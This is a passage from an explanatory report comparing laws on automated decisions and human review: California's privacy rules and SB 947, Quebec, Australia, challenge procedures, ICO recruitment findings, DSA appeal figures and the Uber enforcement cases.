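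However, the company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Some decisions on hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work are also exempt. Many people will therefore get an appeal after the decision, much as in Europe, or no alternative.

After a decision, people can ask about the system's logic and their own outcome. Businesses may leave out trade secrets, whereas in the EU a regulator or court has to weigh a disputed secret against the person's rights. The agency also dropped a proposed duty to notify people of adverse decisions, so a rejected tenant has to know already that they can ask. Only the agency and the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, because the privacy act does not let consumers sue over them.

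### California's law on discipline and dismissal

The governor signed the second set of rules, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), said it would be the first such law in the United States. The law applies to public and private employers and covers automated systems that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

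If an employer relies *primarily* on a system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The reviewer could interview witnesses or check the personnel file and the employee's work. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

This is more specific than the European rules about what the human should do, but the wording leaves a large gap because the reviewer may use other relevant information *or* the data that produced the output. A manager who merely re-counted the late arrivals logged by a faulty clocking-in system could therefore claim to have corroborated the output.

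An earlier version was stricter on this point and required reviewers to compile their own evidence, according to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American laws on human review. The amendments also removed other protections. The bill had covered account deactivations, given workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages, according to the earlier summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final law covers only employees, so it probably leaves out most ride-hailing drivers, whom California generally treats as contractors.

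When the employer announces the decision, it must state in a separate notice that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also give a contact for more information, but it does not have to give the reasons for the decision. Employees can request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used, but a description is less useful than a copy for finding an error. For example, an employee who suspected that a time clock was faulty would need the recorded times, not a statement that the system used attendance data.

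The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This helps enforcement because the employer holds most of the evidence. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that unlawfully dismissed 40 people would owe $20,000 in civil penalties, although a court could also award punitive damages.

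Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 law avoids much of this criticism by covering fewer decisions, but it doesn't give job applicants the protection the 2025 bill would have.

### Quebec and Australia

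Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, gives people a right to be heard when a business uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means. The decision need not be significant, so the section covers more decisions than Article 22 in this respect. It does not ban automated decisions or require a special legal ground for them.

By the time it announces the result, the business must tell the person that the decision was automated. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters behind the decision. It must also tell the person that they can have the information corrected. The business must give the person an opportunity to submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

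This would help the loan applicant, who would receive the notice with the refusal, see the missed payment in the data, and be able to send the tenancy agreement to an employee who could reverse the result. But section 12.1 does not expressly require that employee to reconsider the case or answer the applicant's points. The province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can fine a business up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for failing to give the notice or the opportunity to comment.

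From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but not to provide human review. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The policy must list the kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions involved, separating decisions the program makes alone from those it contributes to.

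The lender would have this duty even if it used a fixed formula instead of AI, because a formula counts as a computer program. It would also have the duty if a loan officer approved each refusal, as long as the score contributed substantially to the decision. However, the privacy policy needs to mention only the kinds of information used, such as "repayment history", and few people read privacy policies. This rule alone does not give the applicant individual notice, reasons or a right to ask for human intervention.

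If the new rule had applied during the Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency would have had to disclose that software used income data to help raise debts. Journalists and welfare groups might have asked questions sooner. But the rule would not have required the agency to disclose that it averaged annual income or to check any individual debt. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the rule.

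### Solely automated or assisted?

A law limited to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. This would not count as meaningful involvement in the EU, the UK or California, but someone would have to discover and prove how the manager had worked.

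Khan found the same problem in other American states. Some bills would excuse a business from disclosing that it used AI if a human reviewed the result in any way, so even a cursory review could become an "escape clause".

Covering assisted decisions removes much of this incentive but requires more organisations to comply. When California's privacy agency narrowed its draft, the projected cost of the rules on automated decisions fell by 83%, according to the National Law Review. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, who had earlier joined Margot Kaminski in arguing for a right to contest AI decisions, described the new version as "cut to the bone". Only part of the 83% fall reflects the cost of covering assisted decisions, because the agency also removed whole categories of decisions and some rules on advertising and AI training.

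The burden also depends on the duty. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applications a year with the help of a score. Once the lender has built the software, adding an explanation to each refusal takes little extra work. Having a loan officer spend 20 minutes on each one would take 1,000 hours. A law can therefore require disclosure for all assisted decisions and reserve human review for the most harmful ones, much as the Platform Work Directive does.

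There is little reason to make disclosure depend on whether a human took part. An applicant who is refused a loan because of a missed payment needs to know the reason, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. American credit law already requires lenders to give reasons in both cases.

Laws that cover assisted decisions still need a threshold, and organisations may try to stay below it. Under SB 947, an employer that treats a score as one factor among several might avoid both the notice and the duty to corroborate. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted a related difficulty in the vetoed 2025 bill, which gave no clear guidance on when relying "primarily" on a system became relying "solely" on it. SB 947 uses both words without defining either.

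Reserving a decision for humans does not guarantee that they will make it well. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering the new problems the combination creates. The Platform Work Directive partly avoids the trap by giving reviewers training, authority and protection from punishment. SB 947 requires the reviewer to corroborate the output but does not require training or set aside time for the work.

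Some states go further and keep algorithms out of certain decisions. Khan reports that Texas prohibits their use in denying healthcare benefits, while a 2026 Washington law lets an algorithm recommend a denial but requires a physician to review it. A ban prevents a reviewer from simply approving whatever the algorithm decides, but it also rules out software that might catch a doctor's mistake.

| Law and start date | Decisions covered | What the human must do | What the organisation must disclose, and when | Who enforces it |
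|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (Article 86 possibly earlier) | Decisions that listed high-risk systems make or help to make | Oversee the system, with power to override it | Use of the system; its role and the main elements of a significant decision on request | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU Platform Work Directive, due in national law by 2 December 2026 | Decisions about platform workers that a system takes or supports | Decide on suspending or closing accounts, and review decisions on request | Main parameters by the first working day; written reasons by the day a serious decision takes effect | Data protection and labour authorities |
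| California privacy regulations, compliance by 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions without human involvement | Hear appeals, if the business offers these instead of an opt-out | Notice before use; logic and outcome on request | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 947, 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer relies primarily on it | Notice with the decision if the employer relied primarily on a system; description of the data on request | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
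| Quebec section 12.1, September 2023 | All decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Receive the person's observations, with power to review the decision | Notice by the time of the decision; data, reasons and main factors on request | Commission d'accès à l'information |
| Australian Privacy Act, 10 December 2026 | Significant decisions that a program makes or contributes to substantially | Nothing | Kinds of data and decisions, in the privacy policy | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner |

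## How does a challenge work in practice?

Under most of these laws, the person affected must start the challenge. For example, someone refused a loan has to find out that software made the decision, obtain the data and the reasons, and persuade a loan officer to look again. If that fails, they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

### From refusal to a new decision

A lender has one month to respond to a request for access, correction or human intervention, or three months if the request is complex or the applicant has made several. A lender that needs the extra time must tell the applicant within the first month and explain why. The ICO's draft guidance gives the same limits for the UK.

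| Step | Time limit | Cost to the applicant | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that software decided | EU: when the lender collects the data; UK: with the decision as well | None | Nothing |
| Ask for the data and the reasons | One month, or three with an extension | None | Their identity, if the lender has reasonable doubts |
| Send evidence and ask for human intervention | One month, or three with an extension | Their own time | Why the decision is wrong |
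| Complain to the regulator | Three months for news of progress or the outcome | Their own time | What the lender did |
| Sue | Depends on the court | Legal fees, and possibly the lender's costs | A breach and, for compensation, the harm it caused |

Suppose the refusal arrives on 1 March. The applicant asks the lender for their data, asks the credit agency for the full entry, has it corrected, and only then asks a loan officer to reconsider. The new decision comes on 1 July if each of these four requests takes a month, and on 1 March the following year if each takes three.

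The applicant can save time by combining steps. The ICO notes that people may in practice give their point of view, ask for human intervention and contest the decision at the same time. If the refusal gave the date of the missed payment, the applicant could reply the same day with their tenancy agreement and have a new decision by 1 April. They would still need the agency to correct its file, or the next lender might refuse them too.

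Contesting a decision means asking the organisation to change it, whereas making representations means giving one's side of the story. Neither the GDPR nor the UK statute defines what counts as a good reason for changing a decision. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to set up a process for challenges or appeals, and adds that this "doesn't have to be complicated".

The applicant's chances therefore depend on what they dispute. A tenancy agreement can prove that the missed payment belongs to someone else. It is harder to contest the size of the 60-point deduction for moving house, because the lender can reply that this is its policy. The applicant would probably need another law, such as a ban on discrimination, to show that the policy is unlawful.

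The lender's reply may also be uninformative. If the lender refuses to act on a request, the GDPR requires it to give reasons and mention the right to complain or sue. But a lender that reviews the case and upholds its original decision could argue that it has acted on the request. It might write only, "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands." The applicant could not tell whether anyone had opened the tenancy agreement. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem by requiring a reasoned reply.

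### Who has to prove what?

Neither the GDPR nor the ICO's draft sets a general rule on the burden of proof in a challenge. In practice the applicant has to produce the first evidence, because the lender does not know who lived at the address two years ago. But controllers must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that they do. Once the agency has seen the tenancy agreement, it would struggle to justify leaving the entry on the applicant's file.

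A lender that claims a loan officer was meaningfully involved should be able to prove it. Uber failed to prove such involvement for three drivers in Amsterdam. The lender does not have to prove that refusing the loan was right, because the GDPR does not oblige anyone to lend. Even if the applicant has a score of 548, the lender might have raised its pass mark or its interest rates since March.

### Does the decision stay in force?

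Under the GDPR and the UK rules, asking for human intervention does not automatically suspend a decision. This makes little difference to the loan applicant, since suspending a refusal would not give them the money. It matters much more to someone losing an income they already had. If a platform blocks a driver who earns €2,500 a month and takes the full three months to review the case, the driver loses €7,500.

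Other laws may pause a decision's effects during a challenge. In Germany, an objection to an administrative decision generally suspends it, with exceptions that include taxes. A court may also be able to order a company to restore an account until it has heard the case. The ICO's draft suggests that organisations designing their procedures consider how far people can reverse or reduce a decision's effects within a given time. A platform that followed this advice would review a blocked account within days.

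### Regulators, ombudsmen and courts

If the loan officer upholds the refusal, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority free of charge. The authority can fine the lender and order it to answer a request or correct its data, but cannot order it to grant the loan. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not update the applicant on it within three months, the applicant can take the authority to court.

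A regulator does not have to investigate every complaint to the end. In *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal in England held that the ICO need not reach a firm conclusion on whether the organisation broke the law. Since June 2026, UK controllers have also had to run their own complaints procedure and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

Borrowers in the UK can also take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, normally once the lender has had eight weeks to resolve it. The ombudsman can award compensation, and its final decision binds the lender if the borrower accepts it.

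Suing for compensation under the GDPR requires more proof. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the case of the man whom an algorithm had linked to a political party he did not support, the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must show that the breach caused harm, although the harm need not be serious. The loan applicant might show that they had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, but they would also have to prove that the breach caused this.

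### What the ICO found in recruitment

All these steps depend on the organisation knowing that it has made a solely automated decision. Many of the more than 30 employers who contributed to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, apparently did not know they had made such decisions.

The employers used software early in recruitment to score CVs, assess games and psychometric tests, or evaluate candidates' answers in video interviews. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, they struggled most to combine efficiency with meaningful human involvement when rejecting candidates. Because they thought the software only supported recruiters, they had not set up the safeguards for automated decisions. But many had ordinary procedures that let candidates contest a rejection and reach a person, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

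An ordinary complaints procedure is less useful to a candidate who does not know that software rejected them. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) advises people to ask how an employer reached its decision and to request a second look by "a real person". But an employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions may reply that the right to human intervention does not apply. The candidate would then have to show that nobody considered their application, but only the employer has the evidence.

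The right of access might provide evidence of whether a person was involved in the decision. The bank customer in *Pankki S* could learn when staff had consulted his data, and a rejected candidate could ask when anyone opened their application. If the log showed that nobody had opened it before the rejection, the employer could hardly claim that a person was meaningfully involved.

The *Key findings* also describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs and gives eligible candidates an automated personality assessment. Suppose the software rejects 9,000 of them. If 1% of those rejected ask for human intervention and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs 30 hours of staff time. If 20% ask, it needs 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Much of the saving from automation therefore depends on most people not using their rights.

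The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to candidates. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more careful than others, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

### How common are automated decisions and what do challenges cost?

Surveys probably understate how many organisations make automated decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Among large businesses, the figure was 10%. The ICO estimates that about 44,000 businesses use it, and notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead. If they are wrong about that label as often as the employers in the recruitment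 report, the true number could be much higher.

The same assessment puts the cost of reading the new guidance at £111 per organisation, or about £4.9 million if all 44,000 businesses read it once. It lists the time spent answering people's requests as a further cost but gives no figure for it. The ICO observes that when a system goes wrong, the people affected often suffer the delay, stress and unfair treatment. Organisations have less reason to prevent mistakes when the harm falls on other people.

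### How often do challenges succeed?

Figures on challenges to automated loan, benefit and hiring decisions are scarce. The largest numbers come from content moderation, where the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms are not allowed to use software alone to decide these complaints. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of those decisions.

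Users seem to appeal only a small share of decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. At that rate, these platforms alone would make about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, and 165 million appeals would be less than 7% of that.

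The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025, the European Commission reports. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much a success rate depends on the method of counting:

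| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. The rate rises to 88% if the default decisions count as successes. The centre examined the content and disagreed with the platform in 17% of all its decisions.

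Results also varied by type of decision, with the centre overturning 63% of decisions to leave up reported content but only 35% of the account suspensions it could review. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms did not supply enough material for the rest. Even users who win by default may not get their accounts back, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. Decisions took 65 days on average.

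*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that outside bodies handle few cases and that users choose which disputes to bring, so a 52% reversal rate at these bodies does not mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong. The paper treats the reversals as evidence about decisions that platforms wrongly upheld, although the DSA also lets users go to an outside body without first appealing to the platform.

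An organisation's internal reviews can change both rates. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 complaints, of which 40 are justified. Lender A corrects 35 of its mistakes, and the other 65 applicants go to an ombudsman who always decides correctly. Five of them win, or about 8%. Lender B corrects nothing. If all 100 of its applicants go to the same ombudsman, 40% win. Someone who saw only the internal reversal rates, 35% for A and zero for B, might wrongly conclude that B made fewer mistakes.

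Common reporting rules have not solved the problem. Trujillo and colleagues studied the first reports that eight platforms published under a standard EU format, and found problems with consistency and completeness at all of them. Some platforms' reports conflicted with the information they gave in the EU's public database.

### Why few people challenge a decision

In a survey cited by the ICO's impact assessment, 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input. But people often do not know when software has made a decision about them, and the ICO adds that unclear procedures and poor explanations can discourage those who do know from challenging it.

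The effort may also exceed what one person stands to gain. Suppose the refused applicant borrows €10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate two percentage points higher. The mistake costs them about €200 in the first year. They might spend ten hours collecting documents and writing letters, and an hour with a lawyer could cost more than they would recover. The same mistake by the agency in 5,000 files would cost borrowers about €1 million a year, but none of them would have much reason to sue.

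A correct decision would come too late for many people. A job may be filled before the employer has to answer, and a home buyer may lose the house while waiting for the credit agency.

### Acting for a group

Unions and associations can share the cost of a challenge among many people and compare their cases. Fortune (2020) reported that the App Drivers and Couriers Union was raising money from the public for its Dutch case against Uber. The union wanted its members to see the notes and tags that Uber attached to their profiles, on matters such as professionalism and navigation skills. A union that sees hundreds of profiles can look for a pattern in bad tags that a single driver might put down to a personal quarrel.

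The French drivers' complaint shows what a group can achieve with a regulator's help. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on their behalf about their difficulties in exercising their rights, according to the CNIL's *UBER* (2024), and the association added to the complaint in 2021.

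The Dutch authority fined Uber three times in response. According to the CNIL, the first fine was €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and the second was €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The third, issued in August 2026 for automated deactivations, was nearly three times as large as the second. The authority could demand internal records that a single driver would have had to sue for, and its findings covered Uber's general practice as well as the complainants' cases.

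However, the drivers waited six years for the decision on deactivations, and Uber's appeal was still pending in October, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company were also unresolved in August, according to PPC Land. Cross-border cases may become faster from April 2027, when a new EU regulation will generally give the lead authority up to 15 months to propose a decision, or longer in complex cases.

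The fines do not compensate the drivers, because the money goes to the state. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io is therefore preparing a class action. Such claims are harder to bring in the UK. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claim did not show what harm each user had suffered.

### Recruitment checks in 2027

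Regulators can also investigate without a complaint. Each year, the EU's data protection authorities choose a topic for coordinated enforcement. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* lists the right of access as the topic for 2024 and the right to erasure for 2025.

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated action for 2027. The action will focus on candidate-screening tools, including those that use AI. Data protection authorities will examine how employers comply with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Each authority decides whether to take part, so the action may not cover every EU country. The board has said only that it will start during 2027.

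Inspections by an authority could reach employers that do not realise they are making automated decisions, because the authority can examine an employer's logs without waiting for a rejected candidate to suspect that nobody read the application.
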